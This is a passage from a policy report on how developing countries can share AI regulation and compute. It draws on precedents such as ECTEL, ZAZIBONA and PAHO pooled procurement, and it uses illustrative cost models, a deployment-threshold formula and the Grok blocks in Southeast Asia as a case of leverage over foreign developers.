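If the office costs $6 million a year and six states share it equally, each pays $1 million plus its own coordination costs. Sharing saves money unless those costs reach $5 million a year per state, or $30 million for the group, which is very unlikely.

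But this comparison overstates the benefit of sharing, because few small states would build a $6 million office alone. They would hire two people, use foreign test reports or go without. If the office's work is worth $1.5 million a year to a state, sharing pays only if its coordination cost is below $500,000.

Coordination also becomes harder as a group grows. The table assumes that each member spends $100,000 a year coordinating with each of the others.

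| Members | Share of the office | Coordination cost | Total per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.0 million | $0.1 million | $3.1 million |
| 6 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million |
| 8 | $0.75 million | $0.7 million | $1.45 million |
| 12 | $0.5 million | $1.1 million | $1.6 million |
| 20 | $0.3 million | $1.9 million | $2.2 million |

On these assumptions, the best size is about eight members. If all 55 members of the African Union joined, each would pay $5.5 million, almost as much as it would pay alone. Each member's payment would rise more slowly as the group grew if a secretariat settled routine matters on its own, so a large group needs simple rules more than a small one does.

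Some members will also use the office more than others. Suppose one large country accounts for half the tests and the other five for a tenth each. If they pay by use, the large country pays $3 million and the others $600,000 each. If the large country then leaves and the office's costs stay the same, each remaining state's bill doubles to $1.2 million. Dividing half the budget equally and charging the other half by use reduces this risk. The large country would pay $2 million and the others $800,000 each, so its departure would raise their bills by half.

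Late payment is a more ordinary problem. If each of six members has a 10 per cent chance of not paying in a given year, the chance that all six pay is only 53 per cent. A reserve of $2 million would cover even the large country's contribution for a year.

### Telecoms regulation in the Eastern Caribbean

The closest precedent for a joint regulator is the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL). Five countries with about half a million people in total created it by treaty in 2000: Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. *Treaty Establishing the Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority* (Attorney General's Chambers of Saint Lucia, 2023) contains the current rules. When a company applies for an individual licence, ECTEL checks whether it meets the technical and financial requirements and makes a recommendation, but the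 member state issues the licence. Each state also keeps its own telecommunications commission. ECTEL manages the radio spectrum for all five.

The treaty deals with most of the money problems in the testing-office example. ECTEL's income includes fees and spectrum royalties. If that is not enough, the members must pay their share of the shortfall within 60 days of a written request. They get any surplus back. Ministers can suspend the vote of a member that owes more than a year's contribution. A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and pay what it owes. A reserve would still be useful for paying salaries when a member falls behind on its contributions.

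There is less evidence on results. *Caribbean co‐operation* (DeFreitas, Kenny and Schware, 2001) highlighted cuts in telephone rates during the reform, which the World Bank supported with a loan. But the reform also opened the market to competition, which probably explains part of the fall. ICT Pulse (2015), a Caribbean technology site, judged that ECTEL had let its members "punch above their weight", but that nobody seemed to have copied the model successfully, although the World Bank had promoted it in the Pacific. Even nearby Antigua and Barbuda had still not joined in 2012, and ICT Pulse (2012) thought it unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future.

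Countries can face very practical problems when they coordinate. Poor transport between the islands affected a meeting of ECTEL's ministers in Dominica, according to Caribbean Times' *Dominica ministerial meeting affected by inadequate regional transportation*.

### Joint medicine reviews in Southern Africa

Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia started ZAZIBONA, a collaboration between their medicines regulators, in October 2013. They began with memoranda of understanding instead of a treaty. The regulators had long backlogs, struggled to keep staff and could not properly assess some kinds of product, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa*. AI regulators face much the same difficulties.

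A company must apply to at least two countries and pay each one's fee. One country's regulator writes the first review and a second checks it. Assessors from all active members then discuss the review and agree on a recommendation and one list of questions for the company. Each country makes its own final decision. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* explains that companies can't file one central application because the region has no legal framework for it.

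By December 2021 the assessors had reviewed 333 applications, or about 40 a year. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* found that the median time to a recommendation was 12 months, much shorter than some members reported for their national procedures. Companies chose which products to submit, so the joint reviews may have had easier cases. A recommended product also still needs approval. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines* found that, in ordinary national procedures, the final authorisation step had a target of 14 days in South Africa but took more than 180 in Mozambique.

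All 16 countries in the Southern African Development Community (SADC) belong to the scheme, but only nine are active, because active members must be able to assess medicines and inspect factories. Joint reviews produced 11 per cent of Zimbabwe's new registrations in 2017 and 2019 and 4 per cent in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. Zimbabwe's regulator was a founding member but still did most of its work alone. But it also used the joint reviews to train its assessors, a benefit not reflected in the registration figures.

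### Pooled vaccine buying in the Americas

The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) has bought vaccines for its members for more than 40 years. Each year, every country submits its expected demand, PAHO combines the requests and negotiates with manufacturers, and the members pay an administrative charge that helps fund the service (Cornejo, 2026, *Importance of Pooled Procurement*). In 2025, 42 countries and territories used PAHO's pooled funds to buy $910 million of health supplies, including 234 million vaccine doses (PAHO, 2026).

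PAHO estimates that its members would otherwise have paid at least 75 per cent more for the region's 13 most-used routine vaccines. That is a saving of at least 43 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that PAHO often reports across its supplies. PAHO also says that similar countries in other regions pay two or three times as much for one pneumonia vaccine. These are the buyer's own estimates, and manufacturers might have offered some poorer members a discount anyway. But PAHO's *Over $800 million in vaccines, medicines and health technology procured* (2025) reports that 32 countries and territories get at least 80 per cent of their vaccines through the fund, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily find better prices.

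### Conditions for success

In each case the members needed nearly the same thing. A vaccine works the same way in Peru as in Honduras, and a chemical analysis of a tablet is as useful in Lusaka as in Harare. Only some AI tests can be shared this way. Two countries can share a test of whether a supplier's servers leak patient records, but each must judge for itself whether a chatbot recommends the right local clinic. A regional laboratory should therefore focus on security, test software and checks of suppliers' documents, and let national teams write the local test cases.

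Sharing arrangements also last longer if their funding doesn't depend on a new political decision every year. PAHO collects a charge on purchases, and ECTEL collects fees. A shared AI laboratory could charge suppliers for each test.

In ZAZIBONA, southern Africa's joint scheme for reviewing medicines, the stronger regulators review applications and the others can join in when they have the staff. East African countries could test AI systems in a similar way, with Kenya leading the first tests because it already takes part in international ones. But if Kenya always led, its neighbours' staff would learn little, so each test should have a second team from another country.

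The WHO checks the quality of ZAZIBONA's reviews, which makes it easier for one regulator to trust another's work. A foreign AI safety institute could check a regional laboratory's reports in the same way.

### Regional AI bodies in late 2026

| Initiative | Binding force | Money and staff | Delivered by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union AI strategy | None | Depends on members and partners | Common goals |
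| Africa AI Council | Recommendations only | 15 members planned, budget unclear | Six working groups |
| ASEAN guides and AI safety network | Voluntary | Secretariat assigned to Kuala Lumpur, budget unclear | Two guides, a roadmap and a founding declaration |
| Latam-GPT | None | About $550,000 | A language model |

The African Union adopted its continental strategy in 2024. The Africa AI Council belongs to a separate organisation, Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 countries. Smart Africa's board, which includes 42 heads of state, formally established the council in November 2025 (allAfrica, *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council*, 2025). The council's job is to make recommendations (The Herald, *Smart Africa’s board unveils inaugural AI council*). It first met in person in March 2026, at a telecoms trade fair in Barcelona (Wolfenden, *Smart Africa Highlights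 Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting*, 2026).

The council's working groups cover infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. On 1 December, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an AI Leaders Collective to help these groups through short projects, each on a single question. The announcement gave no dates for the first projects, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026). None of the six groups is specifically about safety, although Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* had urged the council to convene a temporary safety group and set up a permanent regional task force.

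ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024. It added an expanded guide and a roadmap in January 2025 (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). In October 2025 its leaders created an AI safety network to share knowledge and coordinate research. The network is voluntary, and the leaders left ministers to work out how to fund it (CADE Project, *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*). Malaysia expected to open the network's office in early 2026 (The Sun, *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*). In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the founding declaration (The Star, 2026, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*).

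ASEAN members had not settled on common rules by June 2026, when Indonesia was still urging them to develop a joint framework (Awani, *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama*, 2026). Singapore, the next chair, plans to bring national approaches closer together and make it easier to move data across borders (Goh, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, 2026).

Outside governments are offering help. In November Japan announced a partnership with ASEAN on AI safety and security, according to *ASEAN* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik Việt Nam. Australia was promoting its own AI safety standards in the region, according to The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026). With this help, the network could get staff and training sooner. But if members don't fund the network themselves, it may end up testing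 what its donors care about, in the languages they can check.

East African ministers had a draft regional AI strategy to consider in November, according to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). Cooperation in Latin America and the Caribbean has been less formal and more practical. Costa Rica has developed an AI toolkit to share with its Central American and Caribbean neighbours, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Latam-GPT, from Chile and its partners, is the only initiative in the table that has produced working technology. It didn't need a treaty, but it doesn't give regulators new powers.

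A useful next step for the African and Southeast Asian bodies would be to get regulators in two member countries to rely on the same test report in their own decisions.

### How a shared GPU pool could work

Participants at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 proposed regional GPU pools, according to Xinhua. A region could start one by renting GPUs. Suppose six countries together need 2.1 million GPU-hours a year, about what 300 GPUs supply when used 80 per cent of the time. Renting those hours at $2.20 each would cost $4.6 million a year. Owning the GPUs would cost about $5.7 million a year, at $60,000 each and 5 per cent interest. A small office could collect the countries' yearly requests, as PAHO does for vaccines, and invite cloud companies to bid for the whole order. A 10 per cent discount would save another $460,000 a year.

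If rental prices rose and the members bought their own machines, they could guarantee 60 per cent of the hours to contributors, award 30 per cent by competition and keep 10 per cent for regulators' tests and emergencies. Each of six equal contributors would get about 210,000 guaranteed hours a year. Those hours should expire monthly, so that members don't save them up and all try to use them in December.

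When several jobs are waiting, software can decide which runs first:

Priority = share of contributions / share of recent use

A country's priority is its share of the costs divided by its share of the hours used recently. A country that pays 10 per cent of the costs and has used 20 per cent of the hours has a priority of 0.5. Another that pays 10 per cent and has used 5 per cent has a priority of 2, so its job goes first. This lets a busy country use spare capacity without pushing out a small one that needs the machines only occasionally.

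Most language-model training can use public text, which can cross borders fairly easily, but health records need more care. Each country could keep its records on a small local server, train a copy of the model there and send only the updated weights to the pool, which would combine them. Mozilla's chief technology officer recommended this method, called federated learning, at a panel covered in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026). It reduces the risk of exposing patient data but doesn't remove it, because weights can sometimes reveal details of the records used in training.

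When data does move to the host country, members will worry that the host's police or courts could demand it. ECTEL's treaty gives the authority's headquarters the same privileges and immunities as a diplomatic mission. Similar protection would make a GPU pool harder for its host to search or seize. The agreement should still let a member's regulator inspect how the pool handles that member's data.

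Electricity for 300 GPUs would cost about $750,000 a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $250,000 at 5 cents. That difference is a good reason to choose a site with cheap, reliable power, provided the members can also borrow cheaply. Members could pay for machines and staff through fixed contributions, and for power according to the hours they use. If the host's grid failed more often than agreed, the host would pay for the extra diesel, because only the host can fix the grid.

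### What a joint AI regulator could do

A group of six small states could share four technical staff and each keep one lawyer and one inspector. At the Kenyan pay and overheads used for the eight-person regulator, the shared staff would cost $512,000 a year, or about $85,000 per state. Each state's lawyer and inspector would cost another $128,000. Each state would then spend about $213,000 a year, less than a third of the $770,000 for a full team.

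If a woman in Grenada complained about the maternal health chatbot, the inspector there would collect her messages and the regional team would test the system. National authorities could order a temporary stop while they waited for the team's report, which would go to every member country where the chatbot operated. Each authority would then have 14 days to act on the report's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

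If ECTEL hosted such a team, it would probably need a treaty amendment to have a secure mandate on AI. Its ministers can give it new functions by resolution, but the treaty's purposes all concern electronic communications, and its definition of these leaves out content services. An amendment takes effect only when every member accepts it. Barbados could ask to join ECTEL, but because it is outside the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, all the existing members would have to agree.

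### Rival hosts, different laws and slow agreement

Countries often compete to host a regional body because it brings jobs and prestige. They can share these benefits by putting the test laboratory in one country, the secretariat in another and the GPUs in a third. Splitting up the GPUs would be a mistake if members want to train large models, since 300 GPUs spread over six capitals leaves only 50 in each. Moving the cluster to a new host when the GPUs need replacing would be fairer than keeping it in one country, but the next host would need a suitable building and power supply.

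Countries with different laws can share evidence more easily than they can share orders. A report that the chatbot missed 8 of 100 emergencies means the same under any law, and each national authority can use it with whatever powers it has. The members still need to agree on how to run the test, what to record and how to protect trade secrets. At the Digital Watch panel, Bella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House argued that countries that pool computing power will also need to align some of their rules. For a GPU pool, these are mainly the rules on data protection and security.

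The largest member can dominate a group even if every state has one vote, because it has the most engineers and the most attractive market. Medicine companies in Southern Africa apply most often in countries with large populations or low fees. An AI supplier might likewise seek approval in South Africa and ignore Lesotho. A joint scheme could require any supplier that wants a regional test to apply in at least one small state. The largest member, which pays more, could get more guaranteed tests or GPU-hours instead of more votes. It should not lead tests of its own companies' products.

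Regional agreements can take so long that an AI rule could be out of date before it applied. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in 2014, but it took effect only in 2023. ASEAN's members signed a digital economy pact in November 2026 after several years of negotiation, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026).

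Countries can move faster if they don't wait for the whole region to agree. ECTEL's treaty needed only three ratifications to take effect. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could sign a short memorandum to jointly test one Kiswahili health chatbot, without waiting for the East African strategy. A test in one language costs about $6,000. Even if adapting the marking rules to a second and third country's guidelines added $3,000 each, the total would be about $12,000, or $4,000 per country.

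## Should regulation wait until a country has an AI industry?

Imported AI can harm people long before a country has its own AI industry, so some regulation should not wait for one. The safeguards a government needs before launching an AI system depend on its use. An agriculture ministry can offer farmers AI crop advice with little more than a complaints line in place. A welfare office should not let AI decide who gets food until someone can catch most of its mistakes.

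### Three positions

People who want to build an AI industry before regulating it argue that early rules scare off scarce investment. A foreign company can skip a small market with costly rules, and a local start-up has to spend money on lawyers that it could spend on engineers. Officials who have never seen the technology in use may also write rules that fit it badly.

Adopting AI late also has drawbacks, as Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, stresses in his foreword to the bank's 2026 report. When the Industrial Revolution began, Britain was about four times as rich per person as India, and by the end of the 20th century it was ten times as rich. Britain also ruled India for much of that period, so India's late start with machines explains only part of the gap. Gill adds that AI could automate less than a tenth of jobs in developing countries, compared with more than a third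 in rich ones. In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts saved small farmers as much as $560 each.

Many governments share his impatience. In September 2026, after leaders of the BRICS group of emerging economies issued a declaration that covered AI, The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* reported that developing countries hope to skip whole stages of technology. But governments can build first without large subsidies. Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* notes that many governments are already deep in debt, and recommends better governance and a business environment in which firms can use AI. Clear rules are part of such an environment.

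One argument for regulating first is that harm spreads faster than benefits. According to the World Bank's chapter on regulation, benefits need electricity, skills and working institutions, which take years to build, but a faulty system can hurt thousands of people as soon as a government connects it to an existing service. In the Netherlands, false fraud allegations that relied on AI affected 26,000 parents who claimed child benefits, and the government resigned. After a failure on that scale, people may reject useful systems as well. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave another reason in July, when he told governments "do not wait" because they will have less say in the outcome the further AI advances without shared rules (UN News, 2026).

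Falling prices also leave governments less time to prepare. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the price of an AI answer of a given quality fell more than 280-fold in the two years to late 2024.

Others want to build AI capacity and regulation in steps. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that safety makes lasting innovation possible. Its main example is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile-money service, which it says spread because users trusted its security and the institutions behind it. M-PESA's history fits a step-by-step approach well. Kenya's central bank let the service start in 2007 without a dedicated law, on condition that customers' money stayed in a separate trust account, and parliament passed a payments law in 2011.

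The weakness of this approach is that the second step may never happen. Once a service has a million users, its supplier and the ministry that bought it both have reasons to resist new rules. A government can reduce this risk by deciding in advance when the second step must happen, for example by requiring an independent test before a service passes 50,000 users.

In a summary, the World Bank advises adopting and adapting AI "with care but without delay". That advice leaves open whether a ministry should put care or speed first when it can't have both.

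### Can poor countries leave frontier risks to rich ones?

Gill also advises developing countries to "leave it to the rich world to agonize" about whether AI could wipe out humanity. He argues that these countries should worry instead about missing another technological revolution.

There are two arguments against waiting. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) warns that developers have no foolproof way to make the most advanced models act in line with human values, and that a failure could kill a great many people, possibly everyone, wherever the model was built. It predicts that less extreme harms will fall hardest on poorer countries, since automation could undercut exports that depend on cheap labour and AI weapons could worsen existing wars. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July that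 no country can deal with the technology on its own, according to UN News.

Gill is right about most ministries' budgets. A health ministry in Malawi can do little to make a model in California safer, but it can test its own chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* accepts that frontier risks deserve serious attention but argues that many harms in Africa come from how institutions use AI.

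But ignoring a risk doesn't protect a country from it. In 2022 a ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies cost the economy about 2.4 per cent of a year's output, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. Frontier models now make such attacks easier. Tested backups, quick repairs and a plan to run hospitals without computers would help against both human and AI attackers, so they are worth paying for even if the worst fears about AI prove wrong. Governments can also press for safeguards abroad, which takes little more than officials' time.

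### Do rules drive investment away?

The six economy-wide AI laws that the World Bank lists outside the European Union date from 2025 and 2026, too recent for good evidence of their effect on investment. The best evidence that digital rules can deter companies comes from Europe. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's data protection law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. This is a serious warning, but it concerns phone apps in a rich market, and some of the lost apps may have depended on misusing data.

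Forecasts of the cost of AI rules are less reliable. The Centre for Data Innovation, a think tank, estimated that the EU's AI Act could cost the European economy €31 billion. According to the World Bank, the researchers whose figures the think tank used replied that it had misread them.

There is some evidence that a lack of rules slows AI adoption. In a World Bank survey, about 43 per cent of respondents in low- and lower-middle-income economies said that a lack of policies, guidelines or standards limited their government's own use of AI. The survey covered only 24 such economies and recorded officials' opinions, so it is weak evidence about private investment. When the Bank asked firms why they had not adopted AI, the main reasons they gave were lack of knowledge and high cost.

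The argument that rules build trust also applies differently in developing countries, which have less need of rules to win people over at the start but more trust to lose. In a survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones.

Environmental regulation delayed a Google data centre in Chile, a high-income country, and changed its design. In February 2024, an environmental court revoked part of the permit for the $200 million project, which was planned for an area with a long drought. Google withdrew its application that September and committed to a redesign that would cool with air instead of water. A smaller country with less to offer might have lost the investment.

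None of this evidence is strong enough to justify always regulating first or always building an industry first, whatever the use of AI. A government can learn more by comparing the benefits a particular system could bring with the harm it could do.

### When is a system safe enough to launch?

Suppose each use of an AI system brings a benefit *b*, and its failures would cause an expected harm *h* per use if nobody caught them. Oversight catches a share *d* of the failures before they do harm.

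Value per use = b − (1 − d) × h

The system is worth deploying when this value is above zero, which means that d must exceed 1 − b/h.

The dollar amounts in this example are invented. Crop advice brings $10 of benefit per use and risks $6 of harm, perhaps because a farmer who gets odd advice can ask a neighbour. An automated decision on welfare benefits also brings $10, through saved staff time and faster payment, but it risks $30 of harm because a family wrongly cut off may go hungry.

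| Share of failures caught | Value of crop advice | Value of a benefit decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4.00 | −$20.00 |
| Half | $7.00 | −$5.00 |
| Two thirds | $8.00 | $0 |
| Four fifths | $8.80 | $4.00 |

Crop advice is worth launching without oversight, although catching half its failures would make each use worth $3 more. Benefit decisions do more harm than good until oversight catches more than two thirds of the failures. A government can therefore build first in one ministry and regulate first in another, and the order can differ within one product. The maternal health chatbot could send appointment reminders immediately, but it should not advise women about bleeding until midwives have tested its answers.

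Oversight also has a fixed cost. If a team that catches four fifths of the failures costs $200,000 a year, the welfare office needs more than 50,000 decisions a year for the benefits to exceed the costs. An island with 10,000 claims a year would lose $160,000 a year, so it should leave the decisions to its officials.

The office can measure *d* before launch by planting known errors in a batch of test cases. If reviewers catch 80 out of 100, the true share is probably between 71 and 87 per cent, all above the threshold. If they catch 70, the true share could be as low as 60 per cent, so the office needs a larger test or better reviewers.

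The model leaves out who gains and who loses. A welfare office can save staff time while a widow goes without grain, and an average can hide her loss. The model also treats failures as separate events, but one fault in a crop service could lead every farmer in a district to plant too early, which is far worse than the same number of scattered mistakes. Officials make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would measure AI against the service people get now. Reviewers may catch fewer errors once they get used to clicking "approve". Finally, the model assumes that a government can decline to deploy AI, but declining does not protect against a dangerous AI system that someone else releases.

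### Spending that helps builders and regulators

A test laboratory can serve both companies and regulators. For example, a start-up with a health chatbot and its regulator both need to know whether the chatbot works in Hausa. The laboratory could publish half its test questions for developers to practise on and keep the other half secret for official tests. It should charge the same fee whether a product passes or fails.

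Procurement rules cost even less, because the government is buying systems anyway. A contract can require human review and a way for people to appeal, as well as test results and access to logs. According to the World Bank, US federal guidance from 2025 requires regular impact assessments, human oversight and appeals for "high-impact" AI that agencies buy. A local company that has met such terms has a customer and evidence to show the next one. The terms should be stricter for riskier systems, since a three-person start-up selling crop advice can't produce as much paperwork as a multinational.

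Incident reporting helps suppliers learn from each other's failures. A clinic could fill in a one-page form with the chatbot's answer, the version, the language and how someone noticed the mistake. The regulator could remove names and send every supplier a monthly summary. Companies will hide failures if they are fined for each one they report, so the law could waive fines for prompt and honest reports while keeping patients' right to compensation.

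Governments have tried supervised trials, or sandboxes, more than any of these. A company tests a product on a limited number of users, sometimes with relief from particular rules. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) cites a major study of Britain's sandbox for financial technology, in which participants raised about 15 per cent more capital than similar companies outside it. But when the economists Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan allowed for differences between groups of participants, the overall effect was no longer statistically significant. Even if participants did raise more capital, that would not show that their customers were safer. Allen (2025), a law professor who reviewed ten years of sandboxes, warns against making innovation a regulator's goal.

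There is less evidence from developing countries. The World Bank cites an analysis of six AI sandboxes, some only planned, in Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand. The researchers concluded that sandboxes are most useful for teaching regulators. Colombia's sandbox helped produce the country's first official guidance on data protection and AI in 2024. However, the researchers found no final report from any of the six, and none of the sandboxes had compared different rules to see which worked better.

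To run a sandbox, a regulator needs staff, money, a clear legal basis and fair rules on who may join. Speakers at a session on developing countries named these as the main obstacles, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *WS #294 AI Sandboxes Responsible Innovation in Developing Countries*. The OECD notes that sandboxes bring less benefit where risks are low or rules are already well established, so crop advice rarely needs one. Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025) divides the work into design, planning, execution, communication, and closure and evaluation. A government should plan closure and evaluation first, by deciding when the trial ends and which results would count as failure.

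A benefits office can test an AI cheaply by running it alongside officials for three months without acting on its answers. Nobody loses a payment because of the AI during the trial, and the office can then compare the AI's decisions with the officials' and examine the differences.

### Who coordinates the work

A health ministry, a telecoms regulator and a data protection office can easily buy overlapping systems and issue conflicting rules. The World Bank recommends a "federated" model, in which one body handles common standards, shared infrastructure and overall direction, while ministries and regulators remain responsible for AI in their own fields.

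A government can put the coordinating body in one of three places, or combine them. The prime minister's office can settle disputes between ministries, but it tends to move on to other issues and may lack technical staff. A lead agency, such as a digital ministry, has more expertise but may struggle to direct other ministries. A council of ministers is cheap and flexible, but it can be slow and has nobody to carry out its decisions.

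In the second layer, a government can add AI to an existing body's duties or create a specialised one. Using an existing body is quicker and cheaper, and keeps people who know the field. A specialised body concentrates expertise, but the Bank warns that it may change nothing in practice if it is underfunded. About 10 per cent of low-income countries have a dedicated AI agency, compared with 39 per cent of high-income ones.

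Egypt created a national AI council in 2019 and relies mainly on existing regulators, although its data protection centre opened only in late 2025. In Bangladesh, the government's technology division is expected to lead on AI, building on more than a decade of digital public services. Neither example is evidence that these arrangements improved services or reduced harms. The model also poses a risk to regulators' independence, so a lead agency whose main job is to promote AI should not control the budget or the cases of the office that may have to stop a project.

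### The order five countries followed

| Country | General data protection rules | Main AI plan or funding | AI-specific rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Law, 2023 | IndiaAI Mission, 2024 | Voluntary guidelines, 2025 |
| Kenya | Law, 2019 | National strategy, 2025 | No general law by mid-2026 |
| Rwanda | Law, 2021 | National policy, 2023 | No general law by mid-2026 |
| Brazil | Law, 2018 | Four-year plan, 2024 | Bill from 2023, pending in mid-2026 |
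| Viet Nam | Decree, 2023; law, 2025 | National strategy, 2021 | Law, 2025 |

Four of the five countries had a data protection law before their main AI plan, but a law may not be enforced until later. India passed its law before it subsidised any GPUs through the IndiaAI Mission, yet it issued the detailed rules only in November 2025. In practice, it is adding enforcement after it started building AI capacity.

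Kenya came closer to regulating first, because its data protection office acted against Worldcoin before the country had an AI strategy. But according to the World Bank, activists asked the High Court in early 2026 to act against the rapid spread of AI without adequate safeguards, saying this threatened privacy, equality and freedom of expression.

Brazil has pursued its investment plan while its legislature debates the AI bill, and its data protection authority has used existing powers to prepare a sandbox. Viet Nam went from a strategy to a broad AI law in under five years. Once there are a few years of results, it will be the most useful test of whether an early law deters investors. For now, the table can't show which order works best, because other differences between countries also affect investment. India, for example, attracts more AI investment than Rwanda mainly because its market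 is about a hundred times larger.

### Three illustrative programmes

The programmes below assume that each country already has a data protection law.

| | Small island state, 300,000 people | Lower-middle-income country, 50 million people | Large emerging economy, 200 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Hire a lawyer and an inspector; register sensitive systems; add exit and log-access terms to contracts | Set up a regulator and a test laboratory; register sensitive systems; launch crop advice | Fund a testing institute and a technical unit for existing regulators; collect language data |
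| Year 2 | Test one health and one welfare system with neighbours | Run welfare AI alongside officials; start incident reporting | Run trials in health, credit and welfare; start incident reporting |
| Year 3 | Keep, change or drop each system | Automate only decisions that pass the threshold | Write binding rules where the trials exposed gaps |
| Three-year cost | $0.8 million | $6.8 million | $131 million |

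The costs are based on Kenyan salaries and the other prices in earlier sections. The island spends about $640,000 on its two staff and a share of a regional technical team. The rest pays for 10,000 rented GPU-hours a year, six language tests and some training. If the island's salaries were twice Kenya's, the total would be about $1.4 million, so it should not also run a sandbox or buy GPUs.

The lower-middle-income country spends $2.3 million on an eight-person regulator, $1.5 million on a four-person laboratory, $1.3 million on renting 200,000 GPU-hours a year, and $1.2 million on 60 fellowships. About $400,000 remains for language data, tests and one supervised trial. The programme costs 14 cents per person.

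The large economy can afford to do more itself. It spends half its budget, $66 million, on renting 10 million GPU-hours a year for researchers and start-ups. A testing institute costs $30 million and a 40-person technical unit about $12 million, which leaves $23 million for fellowships, language data and trials. The whole budget is less than a fifth of what the IndiaAI Mission would spend in three years at its average rate.

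Hiring is the step most likely to go wrong. If the lower-middle-income country hasn't hired its evaluators by the end of the first year, it can still launch crop advice on schedule, but its officials should keep making welfare decisions themselves until the evaluators arrive.

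## What leverage does a country have over AI developers abroad?

A developing country can often change the terms on which a foreign AI company serves its people, but seldom how the company builds a model for everyone. Even Nigeria, whose regulators fined Meta more than $250 million in separate cases, got mostly general promises in the only one it has settled.

### A change in one country or in every country

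The cheapest way for a developer to meet a government's demand is to block a feature for users in that country, which may take little more than a new setting. The developer can also add a filter to the product worldwide. Retraining the model costs far more and affects every product that other companies have built on it.

In January 2026 people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexually explicit images of women and children without consent. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block it, according to Berry's *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (2026). The Philippines blocked it for five days from 16 January, according to ContentAsia.

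xAI said it would stop Grok from making such images in places where they are illegal. The social network X also stopped its Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and applied this to all users worldwide, according to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban*. The two national blocks had worked poorly, and Britain was threatening action too, so it is hard to say how much of the worldwide change was due to Indonesia and Malaysia. Malaysia restored access after X confirmed extra safeguards, which the regulator did not describe, according to The Jakarta Post (2026). A filter on a product is also not evidence that xAI retrained the model.

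### When one market's rules spread

Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2012) describes how the European Union's rules spread abroad without any treaty. A company that changes its product to sell it in the EU often sells the same version everywhere, because running several would cost more. Foreign governments may also copy the rules into their own laws.

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for a jurisdiction's rules to shape what companies do worldwide, and said that only the EU met them all. The market must be too large for global companies to skip. The state needs institutions that can write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers, since investors can take their money elsewhere. Companies must also find it better to follow one rule everywhere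 than to vary the product, for technical, legal or financial reasons or to protect a global brand.

AI may not meet the last condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing views. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, such as risk assessments. Data protection rules, by contrast, forced companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed people's data. The other view is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that has signed the code would find it too expensive to make a different model for each market.

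A country's leverage probably depends on the rule. A developer can show Nigerian users an extra warning without changing anything elsewhere. But if Nigeria required a model to refuse dangerous requests as reliably in Hausa as in English, the developer would probably make the same improvement for Hausa speakers in Niger and Ghana.

Countries that benefit from another market's rules have no say in them. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticises the EU for spreading rules without democratic participation by the people they affect. ITIF is an American think tank that receives money from technology companies, but the objection is fair, because a rule written for Europe may do nothing about a model's mistakes in Hausa.

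The table applies Bradford's first three conditions to four countries. The last column comes from Schwab and colleagues, who did not study Barbados.

| Country | Market | Ability to enforce | Rules on general-purpose AI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Over 1.4 billion people, low average income | Established regulators, but an AI safety institute with no enforcement powers | Mostly guidance, plus binding rules for online platforms |
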